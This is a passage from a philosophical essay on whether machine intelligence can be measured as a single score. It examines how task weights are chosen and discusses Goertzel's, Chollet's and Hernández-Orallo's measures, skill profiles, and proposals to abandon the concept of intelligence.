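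In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, challenges the standard itself. He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding is relative and has changed over time. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and the proof that classified the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. Nguyen adds that a useful truth is worth having even if no one understands it, and an engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always works might well agree.

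Some changes of weighting therefore respond to new facts, while others just protect a favoured result. It helps to ask whether people stated the aim before the results came in, and whether they apply the new weights to humans as well as machines. They should also be able to say in advance what a machine would have to do to score well. The declaration's signatories describe how ideas reach textbooks and students, but don't say how anyone could test whether a machine's proof had helped.

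### A score for mathematical AI

Suppose a foundation wanted to publish such a score. It might measure three things, each from 0 to 1: how many open problems a system solves, how well it explains its solutions, and how accurately it credits earlier work. To test explanations, graduate students could read them and then try to use the method on a new problem. Three imaginary systems get these results:

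| System | Solving | Explaining | Crediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Alexandrova would include four groups in a deliberative poll: scholars of the competing approaches, the researchers who do the measuring, the people who will use the results to make policy, and a representative sample of those affected. Here the groups could be philosophers and historians of mathematics, benchmark builders, research funders, and a sample of mathematicians, teachers, students and engineers. AI companies could give evidence but not vote, because they have a direct interest in who wins.

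Before the discussion, the foundation would follow the second rule and check which comparisons depend on the weights. Suppose the participants' opening views fall into three camps.

| Camp | Weights for solving, explaining and crediting | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly engineers | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Mostly teachers and students | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
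| Mostly research mathematicians | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

P and Q both beat R on all three measures, so the panel can leave R out of its discussion. It still has to discuss P and Q because the engineers' weights rank P first and the others rank Q first.

Discussion might narrow the gap. The engineers could learn that poor explanations make errors harder to find, and the teachers could learn that some proofs are useful before anyone understands them. If the camps still disagree, they need a rule for combining their views. Averaging the three sets of weights gives about 0.43 for solving, 0.40 for explaining and 0.17 for crediting, which puts Q ahead, 0.60 to 0.53. If the camps can't accept an average, the foundation could publish a separate score for each camp, much as American statisticians publish different price indexes for different populations.

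The foundation would publish the separate results, the weights and the reasons for them, the panel's members, and any dissent. It should also publish how far the weights could move before the order changed. For example, if explaining keeps twice the weight of crediting, as in the mathematicians' camp, P overtakes Q once solving has more than about 53% of the total weight. To guard against shifting standards, the foundation could fix the weights for a set period before testing any system. When it changed them, it would publish scores for old and new systems under both sets of weights.

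This procedure still requires someone to decide how many seats each camp gets, and that choice affects the result. Suppose each member's weights count equally in the average, and the teachers and mathematicians have the same number of seats. P then comes first if the engineers have more than about 58% of the seats. Alexandrova recognises this difficulty and says it is still hard to decide the proportion of scientists to non-scientists, how to reach a consensus and how to check unequal power. The foundation could ask another panel how to allocate the seats, but someone would have to choose that panel too.

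A critic may say that the score is simply relative to whoever set the weights. Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, defends a relativist account of the everyday concept of intelligence, on which being intelligent means being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems "that an interpreter deems worth solving". If that is right, the engineer who ranks P first and the teacher who ranks Q first can both be correct.

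A defender of value-based weights can accept this much relativism without concluding that any weights are as good as any others. If the engineer gives explanations little weight in the mistaken belief that nobody will need to correct the proofs, learning the truth would be a reason to change the weights. Alexandrova quotes Anderson's argument that evidence can support value judgements without logically entailing them, as it does with scientific theories. Weights can also be illegitimate because a company chose them to make its own system win, or because the people affected by the results had no say.

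These criticisms sometimes leave more than one acceptable set of weights. Two well-informed, fairly chosen panels with no conflicts of interest could still disagree about how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. P would then be the more intelligent system for one panel's purposes, and Q for the other's. Someone who insisted that one system must be more intelligent overall would need a reason that didn't come from either panel's values.

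## Positions between nature and value

Many researchers still want to measure machine intelligence but have stopped looking for one overall ranking. Some include the choice of tasks in the definition, so that a system is intelligent only over a stated range of tasks. Others rate tasks by difficulty but not by importance, publish several scores instead of one, or settle on a weighting because everyone can use it. A few would rather drop the word "intelligence".

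### Intelligence over a stated scope

In universal intelligence, worlds and goals share a single weight of 2^-K, so a kitchen robot can gain far more from moving objects about than from cooking a meal that guests enjoy. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, gives worlds and goals separate weights and leaves both to the user. The aim was a measure that better fits people and practical AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialised. An agent's pragmatic general intelligence is

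Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and stretches of time T. The weight of the environment is ν(μ). The weight of the goal in that environment is γ(g, μ), so keeping quiet can count for a lot in a library and for nothing in a football ground. V is the agent's expected success at the goal during T, and τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging that goal and 0 if it isn't.

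Suppose the kitchen is the only environment, each goal has one sensible length of time, and the user gives cooking a weight of 0.9 and moving objects a weight of 0.1. A robot that gets 0.3 for cooking and 1 for moving objects scores 0.37. A robot that gets 0.7 for cooking and 0.4 for moving objects scores 0.67.

Some of the weighting is less visible. In the formula as restated in Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a goal that makes sense over many stretches of time enters the sum many times, so τ acts as a further weight. Goertzel also measures an agent's breadth by the entropy of its success across different contexts, and this measure depends on the weights too. An agent that does equally well in two contexts has a breadth of 1 bit if the contexts have equal weight, but only about 0.08 bits if one has 99 times the weight of the other.

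Goertzel's formula leaves the user to choose how much weight each goal and environment gets. Weighting environments by 2^-K, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, gives something close to universal intelligence, while weighting the tasks a company needs done gives a hiring test. Two people who choose different weights can see exactly why their scores differ, but the formula provides no grounds for preferring either choice.

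François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also requires a stated scope, but measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Success alone can mislead, because developers can build in the answers or train a system for a very long time. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

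Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given three things. All three are relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough:

- Priors (P) are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies.
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If a slow learner has to meet the same information twice, it counts twice.
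- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the program still missing when one has both the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

A task then contributes

ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

where θ is the level of skill that counts as a solution and ω is the value of reaching it. Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training, and those that don't lead to a solution contribute nothing. Suppose the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits and GD is 0.4. A system that starts with 200 of those bits and needs 300 bits of experience gets 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, before multiplying by ω and θ. One that starts with the same 200 bits and needs 600 gets 0.5.

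A small example shows how a task can have some generalization difficulty. A system learns in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and is then tested on −0.1, which is true. The shortest rule that fits the training data, "true if positive", fails the test. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one passes. Chollet concludes that a program must be longer to be prepared for the unexpected, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Occam's razor.

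Chollet holds that the scope must be chosen because no ability is general without limit. Tests of running, swimming and throwing would probably reveal a common factor of physical fitness, yet the fittest athlete could not function on Venus. The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route around a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective", and ω is explicitly a task weight, which anyone measuring human-like intelligence would set to zero for tasks irrelevant to human life. Chollet thinks this human frame of reference is necessary because it is the only scope researchers can meaningfully approach at present.

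That is a good argument against an unlimited scope, but "relevant to human life" covers both surgery and football and doesn't determine how much each counts. The formula also has the reference-machine problem, because P, E and GD all depend on program lengths. Changing the machine could alter a length by 800 bits, which is most of the length of a 1,000-bit solution.

There is probably also more to intelligence than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An experienced doctor who no longer learns new skills still seems to use intelligence on each patient.

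*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) avoids assigning values to tasks by comparing the generality of two models only relative to a stated set of tasks and a threshold for success. The choice of threshold can reverse the comparison. If the threshold is 0.5, a model that scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two tasks passes one, while a model that scores 0.6 on both passes two. If the threshold is 0.8, the first model still passes one and the second passes none.

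### Equal weight for every level of difficulty

Difficulty might have a natural scale even if importance does not. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) objects that universal intelligence gives easy problems more weight than hard ones, whereas most examiners would weight hard ones at least as heavily. He proposes sorting tasks by difficulty and giving every level the same weight.

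A task's difficulty here is the length in bits of the shortest policy that does acceptably well in it. An elaborate environment that rewards every action has the lowest possible difficulty, because the simplest policy is enough. At each level of difficulty, the agent gets a mark from 0 to 1 for the share of tasks it handles acceptably, and its score is the sum of its marks.

Infinitely many difficulty levels can have equal weight, even though infinitely many tasks cannot. If an agent's own program takes 80 bits, no task in which it does acceptably well can have a difficulty above 80, because the agent itself is an acceptable policy of 80 bits. It therefore scores zero on every level above 80, and its total score is finite. By the same reasoning, a compact program that could master every human language would score no more than its own length, because no language could have a difficulty greater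 than that length. The proof fails if difficulty includes running time, as it did in the original C-test, because a short policy might then succeed at an extremely difficult task by running for an enormous time. The higher levels would then need smaller weights or a cut-off.

Program length and difficulty both depend on the reference machine, but the effect is milder than in universal intelligence, where length is an exponent. Suppose an agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. If a change of machine alters each task's difficulty by at most c bits, the agent's score changes by at most c. Hernández-Orallo suggests that 200 levels would be enough to test any feasible agent, and c could easily be larger than 200, so this guarantee is weak in practice.

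Agents with uneven abilities lack even this protection. Infinitely many tasks can share a level, so they can't all count equally within it. Hernández-Orallo proposes weighting them by 2^-K and accepts that this still depends on the reference machine. Someone could rig a machine, as Hibbard did, to put almost all the weight at each of 200 levels on one task, and the score would then depend almost entirely on 200 tasks that person had chosen.

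The range of levels tested can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent solves everything up to level 8 and nothing beyond, while another solves 60% of the tasks at every level up to 20. On a test with 10 levels, the first scores 8 and the second 6. On a test with 20 levels, they score 8 and 12. Hernández-Orallo says that it depends on what we are interested in whether failing easy tasks matters more than excelling at difficult ones. The unit of difficulty affects the scores too. An examiner could measure difficulty by the number of possible programs, which doubles with each bit, and give equal weight to equal steps on that scale. Level 20 would then count for about as much as all the easier levels together.

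*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) rejects the idea of a universal scale, arguing that a valid measure of difficulty must be specific to an agent. That seems too strong, since the length of the shortest acceptable policy can be defined for a given reference machine without mentioning any particular agent. But a short policy can still be hard for a particular agent to find, so a scale based on policy length may not match what that agent finds difficult.

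### Profiles and ranges of weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against reducing intelligence to a single number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and see no non-arbitrary way to sort goals and environments into types or to weight those types. One model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. They also see no straightforward way to weigh accumulated skill against the flexibility that interests Chollet.

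They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier that confused a strawberry with a toy poodle would have to rank far below us if intelligence had a single scale. But if intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only a specific weakness, and optical illusions show that people have such weaknesses too. Similarly, a language model's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has the other abilities that may go with such scores in people.

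There are many plausible weightings, but an overall comparison of two systems isn't arbitrary if they all agree on it. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

A system's intelligence can be described by a profile of separate abilities instead of a single total. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes 18 scales for what test questions demand and what systems can do. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 dimensions from this framework, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how much of each ability a question requires, from 0 to 5. Researchers can then predict whether a system will succeed at a new task by comparing the task's demands with the system's abilities. Suppose a task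 requires 4 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in social understanding. A system with abilities of 5 and 2 should succeed, while one with 3 and 5 probably won't, even though its abilities add up to more.

Using a profile this way doesn't require anyone to decide which abilities matter most. Averaging the profile would bring that question back, because the choice of which abilities to list would affect how much each kind counts. In *Scales++*, for example, five of the 16 abilities are kinds of knowledge and only one is about understanding other minds, so knowledge would count for more.

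A compromise between a profile and a single score is to agree on a range of weights and make only the comparisons that hold throughout it. Take four imaginary systems and two tasks:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Birch | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cedar | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Elm | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If task 1 has weight w and task 2 has the rest, the comparisons depend on the range of w as follows:

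| Agreed range for w | What holds throughout the range |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Birch and Cedar each beat Elm |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Ash, Birch and Cedar each beat Elm |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Birch is first and Elm last, with Ash and Cedar unranked |
| 0.52 to 0.55 | Birch, Ash, Cedar, Elm |

With no limit on w, only dominance can settle a comparison, and it settles two of the six pairs. In the other four, the leader changes at some value of w. Ash overtakes Elm at 0.25, Cedar at 0.5 and Birch at 0.6, while Birch overtakes Cedar at 0.4. Limiting w to a range settles each pair whose crossover value lies outside that range. Narrowing the range can therefore add comparisons but never reverse one, and once it contains no crossover values, the partial order becomes a full ranking.

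This approach does not rank close rivals. On the Intelligence Index, for example, an agreed weight of 20% to 50% for science would leave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra unranked against each other.

People may find it easier to agree on a range of weights than on exact ones, and both facts and values can help set that range. The structure of the physical world is a reason to exclude weightings that give almost all the weight to patternless tables, and a hospital's needs would exclude many more, but somebody still has to defend the limits. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent. Anyone who makes this claim needs to show that the standards the systems fail are unreasonable.

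### Weights by agreement

People can also adopt a weighting just because it is useful to share one. Chollet offers the learning measure partly for this reason, as a guide for research and not as the "one true" definition of intelligence. With shared weights, people can compare this year's systems with last year's, and developers can't each pick the weights that suit them. For these purposes, keeping the weights fixed matters more than getting them right.

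An index with agreed weights may not explain a system's behaviour. Suppose someone explains why a model wrote a good program by citing its score of 58 on an index. If programming tests make up a quarter of the index, part of that explanation is only that the model programs well because it programs well. The rest of the score, from physics or office work, helps to explain the program only if those abilities have something in common with programming. Whether they do depends on how the model works, not on the agreed weights.

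A score can be useful for prediction without explaining anything, but an average is a poor guide once the mix of tasks changes. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make this point with two systems that have the same average, though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy, and one system solves only the easy tasks while the other solves only the hard ones. Both score 0.5, but in a job where 80% of the tasks are easy, the first would succeed 80% of the time and the second 20%.

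Dhar and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning that grew out of Chollet's proposal, did not necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences.

A conventional score can still predict well while the tasks stay similar and the abilities stay correlated. A buyer with a particular job in mind would do better to find out which weights best predict success at it, which would justify those weights for that job only. An agreement among developers also does not settle whether the weights are fair to other people the score affects.

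### Doing without the word

The philosopher Shannon Vallor wants scientists to abandon the concept of general intelligence, as they abandoned phlogiston and the aether. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off phlogiston, and nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through the aether. In an October 2025 post, quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, Vallor calls general intelligence an outdated concept that "does not refer to anything real". On this view, a richer scientific account can explain whatever the concept was used to explain.

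The comparison with phlogiston suits some uses of "intelligence" better than others. Chemists dropped phlogiston, the supposed cause of burning, when oxygen provided a better explanation. Psychologists could likewise drop Spearman's g, which was also supposed to be a cause, if mutualism turned out to explain the correlations between test scores. But if "intelligence" only summarizes performance, as a price index summarizes prices, then its failure to name a substance or a cause is no reason to drop it.

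4gravitons defends the term AGI on similar grounds, comparing it to "word processor". Processing words is not a single ability in any scientific sense, yet people know what a word processor is, and the machines transformed offices without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could likewise mean a machine that does enough tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone. This use of the term is coherent, but what counts as enough depends on which jobs people pay for, so the definition weights tasks by their economic value.

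Vallor proposes that leaders stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask which cluster of capabilities "people and the planet actually need in order to survive and flourish". Answering that would also require weighting the capabilities, since someone has to judge how much each would help. Vallor thus gives up general intelligence as a natural quantity and replaces it with a question that is explicitly about values.

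Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, wants to drop the concept of intelligence, but only in education. The argument is about harm, so it could succeed even if intelligence were real. Schools use the concept to select pupils and to decide who needs support. Gatley argues that low scores damage pupils' self-esteem and that the tests favour some groups over others. In a 1979 study, English children did better than Zambian children on a test using pen and paper, Zambian children did better when the same test used wire, and neither group did better when it used clay. A combined score would depend on how much weight each material was given.

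Gatley considers three ways to repair the concept. Michael Hand defines intelligence as an aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theory, but teachers would have to judge this aptitude, and their prejudices would affect the result. Howard Gardner proposes several separate intelligences, but most of them correlate, so a child who scores low on one is likely to score low on others. Catherine Malabou treats intelligence as a process that belongs to communities, which doesn't help a teacher decide which pupil needs support. Gatley concludes that schools should instead assess competence, meaning what a person can do at a particular time.

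Whether assessing competence requires weighting different abilities depends on the purpose of the assessment. A teacher who sees that a pupil can't add fractions can help with fractions without comparing them to anything else. But if a university has one place left, and one applicant is better at algebra while another is better at essays, it has to decide how much each subject counts. Similarly, AI developers can fix a particular fault in a model without weighting its abilities, but a customer who can afford only one of several models with different strengths has to decide how much each ability counts.

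For AI, Dhar and colleagues propose replacing intelligence with generality, which they define as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q. This is the same weighted score under a different name, because Q determines how much each task counts. In their example, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. Whether a robot that excels at handball is more general than one that excels at polo depends on how much each sport counts. Dhar and colleagues say evaluators need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but evaluators would have to decide what the sample should represent.

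Dhar and colleagues add that evaluators should look at how a model's success falls as tasks get harder, using a measure of spread from *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021). But the success rate at each level of difficulty is itself an average over Q, so the weights still matter. The word "general" does have some advantages over "intelligent", since it is weaker praise and nobody has to think of generality as a hidden cause of success.

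Most words for single abilities also need weights, because they cover many tasks. Translation, for instance, includes contracts, poems and menus in thousands of language pairs, and the best system for Welsh contracts may not be the best for Japanese poems.
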